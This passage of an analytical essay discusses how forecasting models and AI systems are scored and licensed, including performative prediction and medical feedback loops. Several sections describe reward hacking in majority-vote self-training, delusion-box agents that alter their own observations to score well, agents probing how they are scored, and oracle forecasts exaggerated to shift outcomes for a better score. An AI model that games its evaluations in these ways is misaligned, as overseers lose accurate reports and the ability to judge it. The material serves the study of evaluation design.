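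Suppose that a model's six-hour temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 1, and that thermometer readings have an independent error of the same size. The best analysis gives the two equal weight. The average squared gap between forecast and analysis is then 0.5, half the forecast's true squared error. Now suppose that a candidate model forecasts equally well but gives the thermometers a weight of only 0.2. Its average squared gap is only 0.08, so it appears to be more than six times as accurate, and if it ignored the thermometers it would get a perfect score. But its analyses are worse, with an average squared error of 0.68 instead of 0.5, so its next forecasts will start from a less accurate estimate of the weather.

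Services can avoid this by checking the forecasts against later thermometer readings. Errors in the readings add 1 to each model's measured loss, so both models score 2 and neither has an advantage. But readings are sparse in some regions. An analysis from a third model would fill the gaps but would bias the scores towards whichever predictor more closely resembled that model.

The choice of record matters when comparing a machine-learning model with a conventional one. In 2023, Google DeepMind compared its GraphCast model with the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It checked the European model's forecasts against that model's own analyses, and GraphCast's forecasts against a historical reconstruction of the weather from the same source as GraphCast's training data.

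### Training on the majority answer

Some developers score a language model against its own answers on purpose, because they have no answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on mathematics problems in this way. The model produced 32 answers to each problem and received a reward for each one that matched the most common answer. This worked well at first, because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. At its peak, the model's average accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

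With the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and later collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, and because its 32 answers agreed, it received almost the full reward.

Later experiments showed the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answers improved briefly and then fell to near zero, although the reward had quickly reached its highest level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model after 846 training steps. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. But both times it gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

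*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not the answer is right. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer has 0.5, training will push the probability of the right answer towards 0. The model would still keep the right answer wherever it was already the most common, so this alone would not bring accuracy close to zero. But giving the same answer to every problem also earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, when the problems are hard, this is easier for a model to learn than solving them.

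They tried three remedies. Training on fixed majority answers from the original model was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems considerably delayed the collapse. They also set aside 1 per cent of the problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked.

Only the third would also work as a licensing test. A test scored against fixed majority answers would reward a candidate for repeating the original model's mistakes, and a test on easy problems would show little about performance on hard ones. Overseers who looked only at the reward would have replaced a good model with a useless one, but checking against a small set of true answers would have been enough to prevent this.

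### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described agents that have a delusion box, a device that an agent can program to alter what it observes. If the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is a function of its choice. One of these agents, the prediction-seeking agent, gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box, because the box's output is more predictable than the environment. For example, it could program the box to always show a blank screen, and then it would predict every observation correctly.

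The agent may not be sure that the box exists. In a simplified version of the argument, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let v < 1 be the proportion of observations it expects to predict correctly without the box. If trying the box doesn't lower its success rate when there is no box, its expected success rate is P + (1 − P)v, which is higher than v whenever P is above zero. Bill Hibbard writes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The simplified version depends on its assumptions, since an agent that had to give up other successful predictions to look for the box might not think it worthwhile.

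The same thing happens under the Brier loss. An agent that watches fair coin tosses has an expected loss of 0.25 per toss. If it programs the box to show heads every time, its loss falls to zero, though the coins are as random as before. Overseers would notice if they had their own view of the coins, but not if they relied on the agent's observations. An agent can exploit its evaluation like this only if it knows something about how it is scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored.

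Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability its model assigns to its whole history of observations up to a set time. It therefore prefers observations it considers unlikely, which can rule out mistaken ideas about the environment. A blank screen is a poor choice because the agent can predict exactly what it will see.

Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not consistently choose the box. Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agent may prefer the environment if it cannot predict the environment and the box cannot produce every observation with equal probability. If the box could generate perfectly random noise, nothing in the environment would be harder to predict than that noise.

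Surprise is therefore not a reliable sign of knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses a related agent that seeks entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its observations are. Noise distracts this agent from finding out what kind of environment it is in, so it might watch tosses of a fair coin forever. An information-seeking agent instead values an observation by how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. It places no value on further tosses of a coin it is certain is fair, or on noise from a box whose program it already knows.

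## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A delusion box changes only what an agent observes, but a performative forecast, such as a newspaper's prediction of a bank run, changes the probability of the event. As before, the response function f(p) gives the event's true probability after someone announces the forecast p. If nobody reacts to forecasts, f is constant. If people do react, a forecast is accurate only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

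### Whether an accurate forecast exists

The argument over whether such points exist dates back to 1928. That year, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed point theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be right.

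For a yes-or-no event, the theorem they needed, Brouwer's, can be shown on a graph. The graph has f as a curve over the forecasts p from 0 to 1, and a diagonal where the true probability equals the forecast. The curve can't lie below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate. If f is also never as steep as the diagonal, whether rising or falling, the two meet only once.

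Suppose a politician's supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so that publishing a forecast p makes her chance of winning f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.9 would make her chance 0.45, and a forecast of 0.3 would make it 0.75, so either forecast would be inaccurate once published. A forecast of 0.6 would be accurate because her chance would then be 0.6.

A jump in f can remove the fixed point. For example, a school might give extra help to every pupil whose forecast chance of dropping out is at least 0.5. If the help always works, and pupils who don't get it always drop out, then any forecast of 0.5 or more makes the true probability 0 and any lower forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is accurate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this response function in *Performative Prediction* (2020) to show what can go wrong when people retrain a model on the results of its own predictions.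 If the school fits each year's forecast to the previous year's results, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The forecast with the lowest Brier loss is 0.5, even though every pupil who receives it stays at school.

A forecaster can get around the jump by randomising. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can always be calibrated, however people respond to them, as long as the calibration test treats nearly equal forecasts alike. Known algorithms can pass such a test even when an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, so they can also pass it when the public merely reacts to forecasts. The forecaster runs one of these algorithms for n rounds, publishing its forecasts and observing the outcomes. She keeps the forecasting rule from each round and picks one of the n rules at random for each new case. With the best algorithms, her calibration error shrinks in proportion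 to 1/√n.

Such a forecaster may still score badly. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is 0.01 higher than any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 lower than any forecast above 0.5. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster can match the frequency of the event on average by tossing a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it, because one forecast is 0.01 too low and the other 0.01 too high. Her Brier loss is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can have in this example, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01. Someone who saw only her forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the events were unpredictable and that she had no influence on them.

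### Three accurate forecasts of a bank run

There may also be several fixed points, and they need not have the same score. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

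The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate if the newspaper prints it.

Suppose the incumbent gives a run a probability of 0.6, the candidate gives it 0.9, and the newspaper tries each model on many similar banks. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the incumbent and 0.09 for the candidate. Both have a divergence of zero, so the candidate's entire lead of 0.15 comes from lower outcome uncertainty. The candidate contains no more information about banks than the incumbent does, but 90 per cent of the banks suffer a run under its forecasts, compared with 60 per cent under the incumbent's.

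A candidate that said 0.1 would also have a loss of 0.09, and most of the banks would survive. The Brier loss is indifferent between these two candidates. It does favour a third, which says that a run is certain. The true probability is then 0.946 and the loss is 0.054, the lowest that any forecast can achieve here, although this forecast is no longer quite accurate. (Under the logarithmic rule, false certainty has an infinite expected loss, and the best forecast is about 0.97.)

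Every strictly proper rule scores some fixed points better than others in this way. An accurate forecast of p has an expected score of G(p), and G is strictly convex, so among several fixed points the lowest or the highest always has the best expected score. Under a symmetric rule such as Brier's, the fixed point furthest from 0.5 has the best expected score.

Oesterheld and colleagues still treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because people can safely rely on an accurate forecast when they decide what to do. They are interested in oracles, AI systems that would make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. Ideally, they write, an oracle would not think about how to influence the world, but if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. A proper score gives the oracle no reason to avoid thinking about its influence or to prefer good fixed points.

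### A better score from a less accurate forecast

Even with only one fixed point, a forecaster can often improve her score by moving away from it. In an invented example, let f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7). The only accurate forecast is 0.7, and raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the true probability by 0.02. The expected Brier loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.6p² − 0.92p + 0.56,

which is lowest at p = 0.92/1.2, or about 0.767.

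| Forecast | True probability | Divergence | Outcome uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |

The exaggerated forecast is wrong by about 0.053 but scores better than the accurate one. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small step away from an accurate forecast adds very little penalty. If the forecaster says 0.7 + e, her error is 0.8e and the penalty is 0.64e². Outcome uncertainty falls by about 0.08e, which is larger than the penalty when e is small. Exaggerating more improves her score until the penalty rises as fast as the uncertainty falls.

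The same reasoning applies to any smooth response function and any smooth, strictly proper rule. The expected score is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). At the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, its derivative must be zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. The right side is zero only if f is flat at that point, so that a slightly different forecast would have no effect, or if G is flat there, so that a slight change in the true probability would not affect predictability. For the Brier rule, G is flat only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f comes from a suitably smooth random distribution, then with probability 1 neither f nor G is flat at a fixed point. The best forecast is therefore almost never a fixed point, unless it is 0 or 1.

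Switching to a different strictly proper rule does not remove the problem, because for any such rule there is a response function f whose only accurate forecast does not score best. If every forecast came true exactly, so that f(p) = p, then for any forecast p* between 0 and 1 some other forecast would score better, because G is strictly convex. A very slight change to f can make p* the only accurate forecast, and the scores then change so little that the other forecast still beats p*.

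### How large the error can be

The formula also gives an upper bound on the error. Let L_f be the steepest slope of f, L_G the steepest slope of G, and γ the least curvature of G. The error of the best forecast is then at most L_f·L_G/γ. For the Brier rule, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is L_f/2. The exact error under this rule is the slope of f times the distance of the forecast from 0.5, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.267, or 0.053. The logarithmic rule has a lower bound of about 0.22·L_f, because its G curves most sharply near 0 and 1, where it is also steepest. In the same example, the best forecast under the logarithmic rule is about 0.752, and its error is 0.041.

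In simulations with straight-line response functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reached the Brier limit of half the slope for every slope up to 0.5. For instance, if f has a slope of 0.5 and the only accurate forecast is 0.51, the best forecast is 1. The event then has a probability of 0.755, so the forecaster expresses complete certainty about something that fails to happen about one time in four. Her loss is 0.245, slightly less than the 0.2499 she would get by forecasting 0.51.

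As the slope rises above 0.5, the largest possible error falls, because the truth follows the forecast more closely. But the best-scoring forecast may be a long way from the fixed point. Suppose f rises from 0.024 at a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays there. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, with a loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0 is wrong by only 0.024 and has a loss of 0.024, so its record looks excellent, although it has turned a likely event into a very unlikely one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the slope can be arbitrarily close to 1, no strictly proper rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is anywhere near the fixed point.

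### Rules that punish exaggeration more heavily

Since the error depends on G′/G″, overseers might look for a scoring rule that makes this ratio tiny everywhere. For yes-or-no events, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K does this when K is large. G′/G″ is then 1/K at every forecast, so the error is at most L_f/K. If L_f is 0.2 and K is 40, any best forecast is wrong by at most 0.005.

The drawback is that this rule penalizes some errors far more heavily than others. With K at 40, it penalizes a small misreport about 80 trillion times as heavily when the true probability is near 0.9 as when it is near 0.1. Training with this rule would give a machine learning system almost no incentive to get low probabilities right.

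Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, even when probabilities are restricted to between a quarter and three quarters. The forecaster's gain from exaggerating is proportional to the slope G′, and the penalty is proportional to the curvature G″. To keep the error below a small limit ε, G″ must be at least L_f/ε times as large as G′, so G′ must grow at least exponentially.

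Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also does best by picking the highest fixed point, because G rises with p. In the bank example, that would mean a run. The mirror image of the rule favours the lowest fixed point. Overseers who know which outcome they want could choose between the two rules, but neither is neutral among fixed points.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness. As people's responses to forecasts weaken, the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks at best in proportion to L_f. A geometric picture suggests why. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. To discourage misreporting in every direction, the surface must curve sharply in every direction relative to its slope. It can do this along a contour line only if the contour itself bends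 tightly, like a small circle, but contours that cross the triangle from side to side can't all bend like that.

This result matters for world models, which usually have to tell apart many more than two outcomes. To get an idea of typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts of five outcomes and looked for the best forecast under the Brier score. They abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes, which left 948. They measured error by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. (Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1.)

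| L2 distance from the best forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| To the fixed point | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 | 0.152 |

The theoretical limit based on L_f was far above the actual error here, by 0.40 on average. The strength of the response also predicted the size of the error poorly, with a correlation of only 0.31. The location of the fixed point mattered more. These averages suggest that the two-outcome examples are not unusual, but they describe response functions drawn from one convenient random distribution, and nobody has shown that real audiences resemble it.

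### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues study the same conflict for predictive models in general. Their example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that follow from its own use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that follow from the stable model's use. Under a strictly proper score, when the model can report any probability, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

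The linear example is a special case of a biased coin that they use to distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones. If the true probability is ½ + μ + ε(p − ½), where p is the forecast, the stable forecast is ½ + μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal forecast is ½ + μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.16 and ε at 0.2, these are 0.7 and 0.767. They are equal only when ε is zero and the forecast has no influence.

Each idea corresponds to a way to apply the licensing rule. Overseers can put each predictor into use for a period and compare the losses, or they can publish one predictor's forecasts and score both predictors on the same events, as in the paired comparison described earlier. The table shows what to expect from each method in the two examples.

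| Example | Published forecast | Its expected loss | Unpublished rival | Rival's loss on the same events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0.9 | 0.3300 |
| Bank run | 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.6 | 0.1800 |
| Linear | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0.767 | 0.2144 |
| Linear | 0.767 | 0.2073 | 0.700 | 0.2047 |

In the linear example, a comparison of separate periods favours a forecast of 0.767, while a paired comparison favours 0.7 whichever forecast the overseers publish. The more accurate forecast in this example is 0.7.

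In the bank example, the paired test always favours the predictor in use. Publishing its forecast made that forecast accurate, so no rival can have a lower expected loss on the same events. This is true of any incumbent at a fixed point, however bad that fixed point is for depositors. Publishing a candidate's forecast of 0.1 would have calmed them, but that candidate would have an expected loss of 0.49 while the newspaper was printing 0.6.

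### Where repeated replacement leads

If overseers keep fitting a new forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one, they replace p with f(p) each time. In the linear example, the forecast moves from 0.767 to 0.713 and then to 0.703, and its distance from 0.7 shrinks by four fifths at every step. Recalibrating the exaggerated forecast once would not make it accurate, because the correction also slightly changes the true probability.

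In the bank example, a forecast slightly off 0.6 moves further away at each step, eventually settling at 0.9 if it started above 0.6 or at 0.1 if it started below. Refitting can also go on without settling. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is accurate, but refitting a forecast of 0.9 gives 0.1, then 0.9, then 0.1, and so on.

For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must vary smoothly, it must curve upward by at least some minimum amount γ, and the data's sensitivity to changes in the model must be below γ/β, where β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If any one of these conditions is violated, retraining can fail to converge. For a single forecast under the Brier loss, f must be less steep than the diagonal.

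They also prove that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if outcomes respond only weakly to the forecasts, the loss curves enough, and the loss does not change too quickly with the data. It then matters little whether a series of replacements reaches a stable model or an optimal one. When the response is strong or abrupt, the difference can be large. In Perdomo's example, a calibrated forecaster has a loss of 0.25 where 0.01 was possible.

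Oesterheld and colleagues prefer procedures that lead to stable forecasts. Repeated refitting, and a version that adjusts the forecast in small steps, improve the forecast as if it did not affect the true probabilities. Under suitable conditions, these procedures reach a fixed point, and which one they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on the score. The researchers argue that an AI system built this way might be safer because it would make honest predictions and would not choose among fixed points to further any goal.

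A licensing rule can undo this advantage. Suppose several candidates reach different fixed points by refitting, and the overseers then install the one with the lowest loss during its own period in use. Although none of the candidates was trying to influence anyone, the overseers' choice favours fixed points where outcomes are easier to predict.

### What a forecaster would have to know

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f. A real forecaster would have to guess how people will respond or run experiments to find out, and a weak response is hard to detect. In the linear example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 lead to true probabilities of 0.68 and 0.72. The forecaster would need to try each forecast on about 1,000 independent events before this difference reached two standard errors.

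Overseers would find the benefit of exaggeration even harder to detect in the scores. The forecast of 0.767 improves the expected loss by only 0.0027. If each predictor were used in a separate period, that lead would reach two standard errors only after more than 50,000 events each. The forecast's error is easier to detect, because the gap between 0.767 and the frequency of 0.713 reaches two standard errors after fewer than 300 events. A weak response therefore gives a candidate little chance of winning a licence through influence alone. But in the bank example, the lead is 0.15 and would reach two standard errors after about a dozen banks for each predictor, and a calibration check would find nothing wrong with either forecast.

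The response functions are invented. The cubic for the bank run illustrates multiple fixed points and is not based on data about depositors. The formula for the error applies only where f is smooth. Perdomo notes that school counsellors, for example, often decide which pupils get extra attention by whether a forecast falls below a threshold. In that case f has a jump at the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that publishing the same model twice has the same effect both times, but readers who had seen a newspaper's forecasts bring down several banks might well respond differently to the next forecast.

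## Replacing predictors already in use

When overseers compare two predictors, one of them is usually already in use, and people have been acting on its forecasts. The record used for the comparison then includes the effects of those actions, even if the proposed replacement has never influenced anyone.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to forecast which patients will suffer a serious complication. For one type of patient, the risk is 0.5 without treatment. Doctors treat anyone whose forecast is at least 0.4, and the treatment halves the risk. The current model was fitted to records made before anyone used it, so it forecasts 0.5 for these patients. The doctors treat them, a quarter suffer the complication, and the model's expected Brier loss is 0.25. A candidate replacement fitted to the new records forecasts 0.25. Its expected loss on the same patients would have been 0.1875,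 so it wins the paired comparison and the hospital installs it. The doctors now see a forecast below 0.4 and stop the treatment. The risk returns to 0.5, and the new model's expected loss is 0.3125.

| Predictor in use | True risk | Loss of incumbent (0.5) | Loss of candidate (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 |
| Candidate | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.3125 |

A longer test or a stricter error budget would not have prevented this mistake, because the candidate does predict better for patients whom doctors treat because of the incumbent's forecasts. Unlike in the bank example, where the predictor in use always won the paired test, here the other one always wins. A hospital that followed the test would therefore switch back and forth forever, like the school that kept refitting its dropout forecasts.

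Scoring each predictor during its own period of use would favour the incumbent, which is the right choice for the patients. But the two forecasts are equally inaccurate, each wrong by 0.25 in its own period. The incumbent scores better only because outcomes are less uncertain at a risk of 0.25 than at a risk of 0.5.

### Updating after an intervention

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues call this kind of replacement naive updating. They compare it to reassessing influenza risk in a population that vaccinated because the forecast risk was high. A model fitted some years later would show a much lower risk, which might suggest that people no longer need the vaccine. A model can also be wrong about a single risk factor. If the first model shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, doctors may take patients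 off it. The records still list those patients as taking the drug at the time of the forecast, so a model fitted to those records will underestimate the drug's risk.

In separate 2019 papers, Lenert and colleagues and Sperrin and colleagues warned that predictive models could become "victims of their own success". The more effectively doctors respond to a forecast of high risk, the less accurate the forecast looks afterwards. Sperrin and colleagues argued that avoiding this problem requires explicit reasoning about causes.

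Liley and colleagues analyze what happens if a hospital keeps updating in this way. They assume that each new model fits its data perfectly, and that a higher forecast always leads to more intervention and so to a lower risk. Each type of patient then has exactly one fixed point, and successive forecasts land alternately above and below it. As with the refitting described earlier, the forecasts converge if the response is weak enough and can otherwise end up alternating between two values. Even when they converge, they do not generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes for a given treatment budget. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which the method of fitting improves but the measured performance gets worse, so overseers who looked only at the scores might reject a better model.

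These results are mathematical, but Akhil Vaid and colleagues used real hospital records in a simulation published in 2023. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), they analysed 130,000 critical-care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston, and simulated retraining a model after its use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once. They found that all three can make models perform worse. Overseers could easily miss the problem in the last two cases. For example, a model that helps doctors prevent kidney damage may also prevent deaths, and so distort the records used to train or test a separate model of mortality.

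In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients have been affected by machine predictions. The study used real admissions but simulated the effects of using the models, so it cannot show how large the problem is in any actual hospital.

### Better scores and worse outcomes

Doctors sometimes give less treatment to patients with a worse forecast. If a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, they may reserve it for patients who are expected to do well. Patients with a pessimistic forecast can then do worse because they were not treated, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

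*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit.

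The table adds invented numbers. Half the patients have one kind of tumour and half have the other, and the model's forecasts were accurate when everyone received radiotherapy. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates patients, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC | Brier loss |
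|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| The same, with a refitted model | 60% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Out of every 1,000 patients, 100 more die within six months, yet both scores improve. The original model's forecast for fast-growing tumours is now 20 percentage points too high, but its Brier loss still falls because the outcomes have become more predictable. A candidate refitted to the new records would beat the original model in a paired test. The candidate's forecasts would also be accurate as long as they led the hospital to keep withholding radiotherapy.

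In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1 after deployment without extreme treatment effects. Whether a rise is good or bad news depends on what doctors did before:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
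| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In each row, treatment changes for only one of two groups. The AUC rises if the group with the better prognosis improves or the other group gets worse. The last row describes a hospital like the one in the first example. If its treatment works, high-risk patients become more like the rest and the AUC falls. The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same. Its creators recommend it only for checking whether a model already in use has done harm.

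They also prove, in the same setting, that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not affected outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference. Useful and harmful models will therefore both become miscalibrated, but the direction of the error may help to tell them apart. If the model forecast that 40 per cent of patients would survive and only 20 per cent do, it may be doing harm. If it forecast complications in 50 per cent and only 25 per cent have them, the treatment is probably working. Refitting the model to the new records removes this evidence.

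Retraining can also deepen the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an illustrative case of a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 puts the patient's chance of survival at 9 per cent. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients below 10 per cent. The patient dies without it, and the death becomes part of the next model's training data. As more such patients go without ECMO, their recorded survival rate falls further.

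The records may not show the error if doctors withdraw life support. For example, doctors may stop treating a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest because the prognosis is poor, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prognosis. In an invented example, 100 patients receive a poor prognosis, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors stop treating all 100, they all die and the prognosis looks perfect. If doctors continue treating 20 chosen at random, about two will recover. The error rate then appears to be about 2 per cent across all 100 patients, and only the results for the 20 treated patients show that it is really about 10 per cent.

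### Evidence from predictors in use

It is hard to tell from field data how much a model has influenced outcomes. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in a test at a large academic centre, the model had an AUC of only 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of admissions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a low AUC can also result from beneficial use of a model.

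Suppose that 300 patients would develop sepsis if nobody intervened, that the model raised an alert for 200 of them, and that doctors then prevented sepsis in 150 of those 200. The model would have missed 100 of the 150 remaining cases, or two-thirds, although it had detected two-thirds of the original 300. But doctors are unlikely to prevent sepsis this reliably, so poor forecasting probably explains much of the real result.

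*Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months without any changes to the models. Any change in their behaviour must therefore have come from their operating conditions. These include the mix of patients, how staff keep records, and how doctors respond to the forecasts, so the design does not isolate the effect of the forecasts.

Randomised trials could isolate a model's effect on outcomes, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of deployment studies, finds only a few. Many studies just compare outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model, and other things may have changed in the meantime. According to the review, many AI early-warning systems have had no effect on mortality.

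Web search offers a clearer measurement of influence. A search engine's ranking is partly a forecast of which result the user will want, and it also affects which one the user clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect with a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search before showing them. They analysed 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google, by 85 participants between September 2023 and January 2024.

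In Google's own order, the first result received 43 per cent of the clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 per cent, and when the extension swapped it with the third, it lost more than half its clicks. Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, so ordinary click data would seem to confirm any of these rankings. The random swaps also showed, as ordinary click data could not, that Google's preferred result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. This suggests that Google's order reflects relevance to some extent.

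Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited the participants personally, so they may not be typical users. But the European Commission had reported a similar-sized effect in the UK when a result dropped two places. The experiment is strong evidence that a predictor's output can influence the data used to judge it, though it does not show how strongly people respond to a stated probability.

### Remedies and their costs

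One remedy is to model the treatment by forecasting the risk both with and without it. For the hospital in the first example, the forecasts would be 0.25 with treatment and 0.5 without, so doctors could see that the low rate of complications depends on the treatment. But every patient of this type was treated under the incumbent predictor, so the new records don't show the untreated risk. Older records do, but if they disagree with the new ones, it can be hard to tell whether the treatment or some other change is responsible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that such models need either large, good-quality randomised trials with detailed patient data, or observational data in which no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome.

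Another remedy is to calculate no forecasts for a random group of patients, so that the incumbent cannot influence their treatment. If doctors would not treat these held-out patients without a forecast, their risk in the first example stays at 0.5 and the incumbent has an expected lead of 0.0625 over the candidate. This lead reaches two standard errors with 64 patients. About 16 of them would suffer complications that treatment could have prevented, compared with 250 in every 1,000 if the hospital installed the candidate. If treatment lowered the risk only from 0.50 to 0.45, the test would need 1,600 patients, and about 80 of them would suffer preventable complications. Liley and colleagues say that hospitals must consider the ethics carefully, since held-out patients lose whatever benefit the forecasts bring.

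Liley and colleagues also discuss adding each new model to the old ones instead of replacing them, in a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed. In the first example, doctors would keep treating patients because of the incumbent's forecast of 0.5, and would use the candidate's 0.25 as an estimate of the remaining risk to decide whether to do more. This avoids the mistake, but the hospital would have to keep every old model running and repeat interventions, which may be impractical or very expensive. In some simulated settings, the forecasts also became chaotic.

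Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best way to find out whether a model is safe to use. Some doctors or other caregivers are randomly given access to the model, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Randomising caregivers instead of patients helps to prevent a doctor who has seen some patients' forecasts from treating the others differently. Such a trial would reveal the harm both at the hospital that stopped a useful treatment and at the one that withheld radiotherapy. But if every update needed a new trial, hospitals would lose much of the speed that change control plans are meant to provide.

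A trial of this kind tests a decision rule, so it may be a poor measure of forecast accuracy. In the first example, a model that gave every patient of this type a risk of 0.9 would do as well in the trial as one that gave 0.5, because the doctors would treat these patients either way.

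## Whether a score won by changing the facts is a gain in knowledge

A hospital trial measures what a forecast does to patients, while a proper score measures how closely the forecast matched what happened to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a better score is a gain in knowledge when the forecast caused the match. They mostly discuss a person's credences, or degrees of belief, rather than published forecasts, but a credence can also affect events, as when a nervous speaker does badly because she expects to.

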